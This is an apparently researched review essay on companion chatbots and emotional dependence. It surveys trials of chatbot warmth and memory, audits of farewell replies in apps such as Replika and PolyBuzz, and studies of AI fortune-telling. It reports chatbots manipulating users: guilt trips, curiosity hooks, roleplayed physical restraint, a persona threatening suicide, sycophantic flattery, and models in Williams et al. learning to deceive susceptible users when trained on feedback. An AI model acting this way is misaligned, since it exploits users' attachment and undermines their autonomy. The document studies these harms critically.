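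Half the participants used a chatbot with memory. Separately, half talked about emotional and personal matters, and the others debated British policy. The table gives average differences on scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm chatbot instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
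| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship later | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warm chatbots also left people 6.0 points sadder that the week's conversations were over, on the trial's main measure of attachment. The large effect of emotional topics on reliance is less worrying than its size suggests, because the reliance measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and people are more likely to get usable advice about their sister than about tax policy.

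Memory had much less effect than warmth. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's recall at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. It shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3.0 points, about a fifth of the effect of warmth, and raised their ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points. Kirk and colleagues report no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including mental health and social connection.

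Warmth made even a chatbot without memory seem 13.2 points more personalised. This suggests that users' sense of being known comes partly from the chatbot's tone. Cold readers have a similar effect on strangers. If a company deleted every saved note but kept the chatbot's affectionate manner, users might still feel known.

Feeling understood and missing the chatbot also changed in opposite directions. Over the month, participants felt less understood each week, by 1.7 points on average, but sadder about the end of the week's conversations, by 1.9 points. If feeling understood were the main reason people missed the chatbot, the two would probably have risen together. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, which weakens this evidence.

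Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to stop, a pattern they consider an early signal of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political ones with a cold chatbot, the estimate was one extra person in every 11. They identified the pattern from weekly ratings and did not test whether these participants could stop.

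Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest, which may have struck people as overdone. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same warmth scale. The typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the setting that produced the most attachment, and models had been getting warmer each year.

Memory might cause dependence by making conversations longer. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce may keep her talking for an extra hour. Neither trial could test this, because Kirk et al. and Akbulut et al. both fixed the approximate length of each conversation. All their participants were also adults, so the results can't settle whether the EU should limit chatbot memory for minors, as a current proposal would.

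### Time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them talk for longer if they wanted to. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

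Their March 2025 paper reported several differences between these groups. But the apparently revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. It reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

In the March paper, longer daily use was associated with higher emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.10), more loneliness (0.03) and less time with other people (−0.05), after controlling for participants' starting scores. Most participants were far from dependent. Their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the study required, though one person averaged almost 28 minutes.

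Fang and colleagues also asked what people thought of the chatbot. Those who believed it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, while those who believed it recognised and was concerned about their feelings spent slightly more time with other people. These links are small and exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that every form of feeling understood makes users more dependent.

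In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from ordinary customers, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection or reliance on the model for support. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. This affects how to read the trials, because a feature could have almost no effect on the average participant and still seriously harm one user in a hundred. With about 330 people in each group, the DeepMind trial would have had three or four such users per group, too few to change the averages much.

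### People who already use companions

The participants in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) instead surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% of the users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

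People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient of −0.48). This association was stronger among intensive users and among those more willing to share personal information with the app. Intensive use by itself was associated with higher well-being, so the study doesn't support a general warning about hours spent on the app.

The result on disclosure is the most relevant to feeling known, because a companion has more information about people who tell it more. Stanford HAI calls the result striking because disclosure tends to benefit people in human relationships. But many people disclose most when things are going badly. Someone going through a divorce has more to confide than someone having an uneventful week, and would probably score lower on well-being even without the app.

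Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship. People with small networks reported lower well-being, but the researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship made that link stronger or weaker. Stanford HAI's article goes further than the paper, linking poor well-being to intensive use by this group in particular.

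Conversations can also reveal dependence that a questionnaire would miss. *From Reliance to Overreliance* examined 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Of these, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance, which the study defines as reliance that is becoming more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. Such behaviour appeared in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%), but the true figure could be higher, since a user who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

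*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier labelled as probably written by teenagers. Some described comfort and a chance to practise relationships, and others described dependence that disrupted school and social life. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and gave extra weight to those that combined attachment with distress or social problems. The posts therefore give a good idea of what dependence is like for teenagers, but they can't be used to estimate how many experience it.

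### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Some users of the companion app Soulmate described its closure as the loss of a relationship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites earlier research in which these users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Replika users described something similar after the 2023 update.

A milder version appeared in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. At the end of the month, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to their chatbot, and about 44% did. They had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left without a goodbye, averaging 65.6 out of 100 compared with 35.9. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once.

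Grief is good evidence that Soulmate's users were attached, but not that they were dependent. To establish dependence, researchers would need to know how the users fared in the following months and whether they had given up relationships with other people for the app.

Grief may also be a sign that memory makes a chatbot much harder to leave, even if it does little to make people like it. Memory lets users experience their conversations as a shared history, according to the study of teenagers' posts, so a forgotten detail can feel like damage to a relationship. Someone who has spent two years telling one companion about her life would also have to start again with another. This effect is speculative, but a five-day trial in which nobody had anything to lose would not have detected it.

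### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Of 1,000 users, 100 have recently been through a break-up. They score 3 on a four-point loneliness scale and chat for 20 minutes a day, while the other 900 score 2 and chat for five. A survey would show that heavy users were a full point lonelier than light users, just as it would if the extra 15 minutes of chatting had caused the loneliness.

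Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps only if the cause was already present. A participant who breaks up with her boyfriend in the second week of a month-long study will probably chat more and be lonelier at the end, though her answers to the first questionnaire would not have predicted it. The link between time and dependence in the study by Fang and colleagues has this problem, because they randomly assigned participants to voice or text but let them decide how long to chat. Both explanations may also be true, since a lonely person could turn to a chatbot, see less of her friends and become lonelier.

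*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to test whether social chatbot use or loneliness comes first. The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

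Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI for company can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. Her caution is warranted because the study was exploratory and one of its two measures did not show the effect.

Experiments that change how much people use chatbots are more informative. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, people who had to hold daily personal conversations with an AI became lonelier, which is evidence against the idea that chatbot users are lonelier only because lonely people choose chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, and blocked more than thirty assistants.

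Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more among those who gave up AI for two weeks than among the other participants. Those who gave it up also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made an extra effort to see friends.

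Most of these people weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed into a chatbot. A chatbot can apparently take the place of other people without seeming to know or care about its user.

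### What the three views can claim

Critics who regard feigned understanding as manipulation can't yet say that memory makes people dependent. Kirk and colleagues give them better evidence that tone alone can make people feel known. In their study, warm chatbots seemed to know people they had no information about, and this false impression came with more attachment. If the impression contributes to the attachment, the critics have a stronger argument against the deception.

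The weak effects of memory are good news for people who defend chatbots as a source of comfort and play. On average, a month of warmth did not measurably harm participants' mental health or social lives, but it didn't improve them either, although other experiments have found short-term relief from loneliness. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who argued about policy. Defenders can say that an adult may reasonably accept a one-in-23 chance of wanting something more while enjoying it less, as many drinkers do, though drinkers have generally heard about the risk and chatbot users may not have.

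The middle view fits the trials best, because attachment depended on a setting that companies control. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests how a company might set warmth too high without intending harm. Participants rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that tests its chatbot on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much warmth users will still like a month later. The deactivation experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. If ordinary help with work can leave people lonelier, some of the harm doesn't come from attachment, and a rule against exploiting attachment wouldn't prevent it.

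### A trial that could separate the causes

A better trial would randomly assign people a chatbot with or without memory, with an affectionate or plain manner, and with or without a daily limit of ten minutes. These combinations make eight groups, and a ninth would have no chatbot. The trial should last at least six months, recruit people who already want a companion, and monitor them closely for signs of difficulty. The groups without a limit matter because memory and warmth may cause harm by keeping people talking. Some chatbots with memory should mention what they remember, and others should use it without saying so, as the DeepMind chatbot did.

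The researchers could measure dependence by ending the trial with two weeks in which they ask everyone to stop using the app and block it, as Zhao and colleagues did. They could then record who dropped out to get it back, how the others felt, and whether they saw more of their friends.

Such a trial would need about 4,200 participants across the eight chatbot groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between users of chatbots with and without memory. The same participants could also be used to test the effects of the chatbot's manner and the time limit. Testing whether memory has a bigger effect when the chatbot is affectionate would take about four times as many participants, if that extra effect were also a tenth of a standard deviation.

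If the chatbot's memory increased dependence only among people with no time limit, it would probably be because it kept them talking. In that case, limiting their time might help more than deleting what the chatbot knew.

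## Do products exploit attachment, and must anyone intend it?

Exploitation is easier to recognise in a reply to a goodbye than in a warm remark mid-chat, because the user has just said she wants to leave. Harvard Gazette reports that about 11% to 20% of companion users say goodbye when they leave, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half do so after a long conversation. When a user says goodbye, the company knows it is about to lose her attention and has one more message in which to keep it.

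### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues tested six apps. They held 200 new conversations on each app. In each one, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The users were simulated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote their messages, and the farewells came from a fixed list.

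Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4% contained at least one farewell tactic, meaning an appeal to emotion or curiosity that might keep the user from leaving. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellbeing, and none of its 200 replies contained a tactic.

The researchers found six tactics. A chatbot might suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), hint at something she would miss ("By the way I took a selfie today"), claim that her leaving hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), press her with questions, ignore her goodbye, or describe itself physically holding her back. Claims of hurt, which the researchers call "emotional neglect", made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all the replies from the five apps.

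Two coders agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, but they used the same categories, so their agreement doesn't settle whether "You're leaving already?" is manipulative. A friend might say the same thing. Replies of this kind were the most common, making up 34% of those coded as manipulative. Excluding all of them would still leave about a quarter of the 1,000 replies coded as manipulative.

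Most people also leave without saying goodbye. If the Gazette's figures hold for these five apps, users see a farewell tactic roughly 4% to 7% of the times they leave. That is a lot of messages across millions of users, but a typical user would not get one every night.

### What keeps people talking

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and randomly received either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the audit. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the user's goodbye. Participants could press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

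The table shows the results beside the share of manipulative replies in the audit that used each tactic. Those shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 Americans read a short exchange on an invented app and rated how likely they were to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would quit the app |
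|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

News reports often say these tactics raise engagement up to 14 times. The table gives 3.60 messages against 0.23 after a neutral reply, which is nearly 16 times as many. The researchers seem to have calculated the increase over the neutral reply, which is 14.7 times, and rounded it down. The same method produces their other headline figures, six times more words and five times longer. But the 14 applies only to messages, and only for the most effective tactic. It is large partly because people sent so few messages after the neutral reply. The curiosity hook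 gained Jessie three or four messages and 82 seconds.

Part of that gain comes from how conversations work. Unlike "Goodbye and take care," the message "I want to say one more thing" leaves an exchange open until somebody asks what the thing is. Asking hardly shows a lack of willpower. But it would account for only one message, and people who got the hook sent between three and four on average.

Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time, presumably because people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. This is the weakest part of the experiment, because people recalled their feelings after the conversation, and the researchers varied the replies but not the feelings.

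What people typed is better evidence. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and found that 75% of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, though a company that counts messages would record their replies as engagement. Many (43%) were polite. Someone whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, and one wrote "weirdo...".

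### Whether the tactics exploit attachment

Fifteen minutes with Jessie is too short for anyone to become very attached, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can exploit curiosity and good manners, but not that it can exploit attachment.

A further experiment supports that reading. The researchers gave 1,160 people either five or 15 minutes with the companion, followed by the curiosity hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at around 57, so the expectation of more fun doesn't explain why people stayed. The hook apparently works much like a cliffhanger and doesn't require attachment to the companion.

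Guilt could have more effect on people who have used a chatbot for months. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had talked to a warm chatbot were sadder to stop than those who had talked to a cold one. De Freitas also describes a comparison of Reddit posts about Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more talk of losing the companion. With both products, people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely than other users to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. A plea to stay would probably affect these people more than it would affect someone who had met Jessie fifteen minutes earlier.

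For attached users, the evidence comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) talked to 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything." Another woman's companion, on an app called Maoxiang, asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and kept asking even though she swore that she did.

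A man who used ChatGPT as a girlfriend mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked how she was. ChatGPT replied that she wondered whether he would stop talking to her altogether once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying her. These users seem to have felt the obligation that the experiment with Jessie did not find. But a sample of 16 people can't show how common this is, especially since some had posted publicly about their relationships and all of them chose which excerpts to share.

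The case that comes closest to making money from a bond involves arguments with a chatbot boyfriend. A 23-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she argued with her boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her and she would have to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and she said, "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast." She then had to pay to continue, though she could have stopped for the night if she had cared less about him.

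### Whether the replies look planned

A calculating company would use curiosity hooks and avoid nearly everything else in the table. Hooks kept people chatting longest, and people who read one in the invented exchange were no more likely than those who read a neutral reply to quit the app, warn others about it or think the company deserved to be sued. Claims of hurt and physical restraint made all three reactions considerably more likely. Yet hooks made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while those two tactics together made up about a third.

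That mix looks more like dialogue from a melodramatic romance than a marketing strategy. But the companies did not have these results and may have misjudged what works. The comparison may also overstate the hook's effect, because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now."

De Freitas draws a more worrying conclusion from the same pattern. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses a hook, so the most effective tactic is also the one users are least likely to punish. This seems to differ slightly from his own data, in which readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company. In an April 2026 talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, he added that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when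 they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

Better evidence of planning comes from the parts of an app that a model doesn't write. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, identified 489 companion apps and walked through 30 of them in December 2025. In two, a user who tried to leave a chat saw a dialogue box in which the companion pleaded with them to stay and suggested that leaving would be cruel. Text in a dialogue box is normally fixed, so a person probably wrote it, and someone at the company allowed its release.

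Neither of those apps was among the ten most reviewed, which include all five apps that used tactics in De Freitas's audit. The bigger products were subtler. Replika's account-deletion screen showed the companion with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?" Three of the 30 apps gave users virtual currency for time spent in the app, including Anna AI Sweetheart, which gave a "gem" for every five minutes. These rewards are clearly not an accident of the language model, though they also don't involve feigned affection.

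Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular apps in November 2025 by telling each one they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's companion asked "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was behind the decision. HiWaifu's character made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away. Paradot sent a picture of a blank face with no text, which could be a guilt trip or a bug.

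These are single messages, and deleting an app is a bigger step than logging off for the night. Only Replika appears in both this audit and De Freitas's. Brigham and colleagues covered all five apps that De Freitas found manipulative, but they recorded what the exit screens looked like and did not count replies to goodbyes. So the later audits confirm that companion apps still discouraged users from leaving at the end of 2025, but they do not show whether the rate had risen or fallen.

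### How a chatbot can cling without a plan

A language model can produce "Please don't leave me" even when nobody asked for it. De Freitas and colleagues say the farewell tactics could come from the model's training or the developers' instructions, and they leave the question open. The tactics have several likely origins, and who is responsible depends on the origin.

One is the text that models learn from. Lovers in fiction rarely part with a simple goodbye, and a model trained on novels and online role-play will tend to continue a parting scene as such scenes usually continue. The model probably learned to write replies like the one about grabbing the user's arm from thousands of stories. That reply even had asterisks around the action, as is customary in online role-play.

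Character descriptions can also lead a chatbot to exploit a user's attachment. A 21-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study began a relationship with a Character.AI persona that another user had based on a character from a book. She didn't know the book and thought he seemed like a gentleman. He turned out to be possessive, objected to her dress before a party, and when she tried to break up with him replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The character in the book had a mental illness, so the model may have been portraying him faithfully, but the experience frightened her. She told the interviewers that she was scared to try such a relationship again.

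Personas may also have affected De Freitas's figures. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, his team talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so a high rate could partly reflect the popularity of characters such as jealous boyfriends. A user who chose a jealous boyfriend and enjoys him may want him to plead with her to stay when she says goodnight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Replika supplies a single companion and still had a higher rate than Character.AI.

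Training on users' approval can also change a model in ways that its makers didn't intend. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory feature could make the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

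OpenAI released the update even though a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had done well in trials with users, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

Similar training had produced more extreme behaviour the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users, while behaving normally with nearly all the others.

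That experiment used simulated users and small models, so it shows what can happen rather than what any product does. But it suggests a company could test its chatbot on a hundred typical customers and see nothing wrong. A chatbot with memory might also identify the susceptible 2% more easily, since a saved note about a user's fear of abandonment is a better clue than anything in a first message.

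A chatbot trained for approval would probably learn different habits from one trained for engagement. Many people dislike being told that they can't leave, so a model trained on thumbs-up ratings should learn to avoid saying so. A model trained to get more messages might learn to say it, because in the experiment with Jessie that reply produced seven times as many messages as a neutral goodbye, counting messages such as "weirdo...". Flattery does well on both measures, and De Freitas's results suggest that a curiosity hook would too.

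At least one companion chatbot company has selected its chatbot's replies to increase engagement and published the method. In 2023, researchers at Chai described training a second model to predict which replies would keep users talking, then using it to filter what the chatbot sent. They reported conversations up to 70% longer. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of farewell tactics among the five apps in De Freitas's audit. Chai may have changed its method by then, or the filter may have favoured replies that were simply more entertaining. Either way, a company's interest in engagement is a poor predictor of how its chatbot will respond when a user says goodbye.

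### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Researchers often infer intention from effect. Rauh and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent", but *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, attributes the patterns to "the likely intention of maximising user engagement". Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", although they interviewed users and no developers. Inferring intention is reasonable for a dialogue box or a gem every five minutes, but the inference is much weaker for a sentence that a model generated while playing a character.

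Suppose three companies' chatbots all send the message "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely." At the first company, a product manager wrote the line for the exit screen. At the second, the model generated it, an analyst noticed that conversations containing it ran longer, and the company let the model keep sending it. At the third, the model generated it and nobody has checked its effect. A user who puts off going to bed because of the message has the same experience in each case.

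The product manager's line is manipulation on almost any definition, because he wants the user to stay and has chosen a claim about loneliness that gives her no good reason to stay.

The analyst's company would have a weak defence if it said it merely failed to interfere, because it now keeps the message for its effect on users. A shopkeeper who discovers that his scales read heavy and keeps using them is cheating his customers from then on, even though he didn't build the scales. The same applies to the quarrels on BIMOBIMO. The quarrels may have come from the model and the message limit from an accountant, with no plan to combine them. But if the company saw that arguments led to payments and was content with that, it was exploiting the woman's attachment.

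The hardest case is the company where nobody has looked. Many people would say that manipulation is something one person does to another, so a message that nobody chose can harm a user but can't manipulate her, just as a badly lit staircase can injure people without anyone intending it. The objection has some force, because calling a message manipulative is an accusation, and someone has to be answerable for it.

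Biologists, however, often describe deception that no one intends. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female wasps, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. The flowers have this shape because earlier flowers that fooled wasps left more descendants. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's plea is exploitative if it persists because it kept earlier users talking, even if an automatic training process selected it and no employee ever read it.

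This gives a usable way to divide the cases nobody planned. If training rewarded longer conversations and the pleas became more frequent as a result, the product exploits its users, and the company that chose the reward is responsible. If the model pleads only because it learned to from lovers in novels, the plea doesn't serve the company's purposes, and "defect" is a better word than "manipulation". The Character.AI persona that threatened suicide probably belongs in the second group. Calling the threat a defect doesn't make it less serious or excuse a company that failed to check for it.

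Someone with access to an app could partly tell these cases apart. Word-for-word repetition across thousands of users would point to a script. If the pleas disappeared when testers gave the same model a calmer character, the persona would be the likely source. To find out whether training had selected for the pleas, an investigator would need earlier versions of the model and a record of what the company had rewarded. Finding out whether anyone knew would require the company's internal messages. Outside auditors can count farewell tactics, but without these records they can't tell which case applies.

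The middle view objects to exploiting a bond but not to the bond itself. Its test is whether a company would keep a feature that earned nothing. This test works for the product manager and the analyst, but not when the company doesn't know the feature exists. Supporters of this view therefore also need to require that a company selling companionship find out what its product says to people who try to leave.

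Flourish suggests that this is possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, takes Flourish's clean record as a sign that manipulation is "a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature of AI companionship". The review is right at least that manipulation is avoidable. Flourish used no manipulative tactics in 200 replies, so its true rate under the same test was very probably below 1.5%. General-purpose models can also let users leave. In one test dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), the user asks for a receipt and wants to leave, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the receipt without trying to keep them in the conversation.

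One app is not enough evidence that the way a chatbot handles goodbyes is a design choice. Flourish's developers may have told the chatbot to accept goodbyes gracefully, or they may have given it a calm, supportive manner for other reasons, with graceful goodbyes as a side effect. Flourish's record also doesn't prove that PolyBuzz's developers chose the opposite, since they may never have thought about goodbyes. But De Freitas and colleagues named the five apps and published a rate for each in 2025, so any of those companies that has left the behaviour in place since then has had good reason to know about it.

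## Does knowing it is a machine protect the user?

A user who knows she is talking to a machine may not know that a particular statement is generic or invented, or that the company gains if she keeps talking. People who defend companion chatbots as comfort and play assume that adults who know what they are dealing with can look after themselves, but "what they are dealing with" could mean any of these three things. Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend Leo, clearly knew that he was a machine, but that doesn't mean she could recognise a stock compliment or had thought about who profits from a long conversation.

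Fortune-telling is a good first test because someone who types her birth date into DeepSeek knows she is using software and may well doubt astrology too.

### What people do with an AI's predictions

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, collected 1,045 posts from the Chinese social networks RedNote and Weibo. About 61% were positive about AI fortune-telling and 6% were negative. But 36% of the posts were sceptical, with writers often asking whether the chatbot was saying nice things on purpose, while 28% expressed strong trust.

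The posts probably make the readings look more accurate than they are. One person wrote that DeepSeek had correctly predicted they would come second in a job interview. If 1,000 people asked the same question before interviews with five candidates each, a chatbot guessing at random would be right about 200 times. Those 200 people would have more reason to post, so RedNote users could know that DeepSeek is a machine and still not see the 800 wrong guesses.

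Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users, who each tried a reading during the interview. Seventeen noticed that the chatbot was catering to them, for example by mentioning a setback and then promising that things would soon turn around. Two of them expected or welcomed this because it gave them confidence, while two others would have preferred a neutral tone.

Seventeen participants rated their confidence in some outcome, such as having a paper accepted, before and after the reading. Eleven became more confident, one became less confident and five did not change. The average shift, counting those five, was 9.5 points out of 100, and the largest was 30. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from discussing the subject with an interviewer.

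Most participants said they based their decisions on their own judgement, their finances and their families. Lin and colleagues conclude that readings rarely changed what people decided but sometimes changed when they acted. One woman who was seriously considering leaving her job stayed after the chatbot advised her not to quit in 2025, though the advice matched worries she already had, so she might have stayed anyway. Another participant postponed a competition, and a third suspended her investments. Delays like these may also change outcomes, since a person who puts off resigning for a year could miss a better job. Other effects were trivial. For example, one participant decided to go to bed earlier after her reading told her to take care of her kidneys.

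### Asking again until the answer suits

Users can also get round an unwelcome fortune reading by asking for another. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Chinese users and collected 1,842 posts and comment threads in a three-week study of online communities. One business owner said that when a result didn't satisfy him, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Another interviewee repeated a question until the answer felt right.

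If 40% of readings are favourable and each is independent of the last, a user who asks up to five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one she likes. Nobody has deceived her, since she rejected the earlier answers herself. She learns nothing about her future from the result, but it may still calm her down. Several participants wanted that calm, and one said she used readings for peace of mind and didn't need them to be accurate. People facing major decisions were more cautious and treated the AI as one more opinion.

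Some of the people Lin and colleagues interviewed trusted an AI fortune-teller partly because they knew it was a machine. One man found it more "neutral and objective" than a human practitioner, who might try to tell clients what they wanted to hear. Yet nearly all of the interviewees had noticed their chatbot telling them what they wanted to hear. A language model earns no fee from a happy client, but its training may have rewarded replies that people liked. Someone who reasons that a machine has no motive to flatter her may therefore be less wary of it than she would be of a palm reader.

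Participants also said that AI would answer questions that a conscientious fortune-teller would decline, such as questions about life and death or other people's private affairs. One said that some older practitioners won't read for anyone under 20. Another imagined a parent asking whether to let a surgeon operate on a child. Ling and colleagues did not test this by putting such questions to chatbots, and one user in the communities they studied complained that ChatGPT had declined to tell fortunes and offered "believe in yourself" advice instead. A fortune-teller who turns away a distressed client protects her even if she doesn't know she needs protection, and a user loses that safeguard when a chatbot answers.

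Neither study was likely to find the people who most need that protection. Only six of Ling and colleagues' 22 participants used AI fortune-telling at least once a week. Posts come from people willing to discuss the habit in public, and interviewees may play down their reliance on it. Lin and colleagues cite case reports of people addicted to consulting human fortune-tellers, and someone in that position might well tell an interviewer it was just for fun. The two studies are good evidence that many users keep a sense of proportion, but they can't be used to estimate how many don't.

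### Believing a prediction written for nobody

The interviews don't show whether people can tell a personal prediction from a stock one. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people believe invented predictions. The 238 participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Each then read three predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly based on astrology, their personality and an AI analysis.

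In fact, the researchers had written all the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. The three versions had different openings, one mentioning the Moon and Saturn and another "digital whispers", but they made essentially the same claims.

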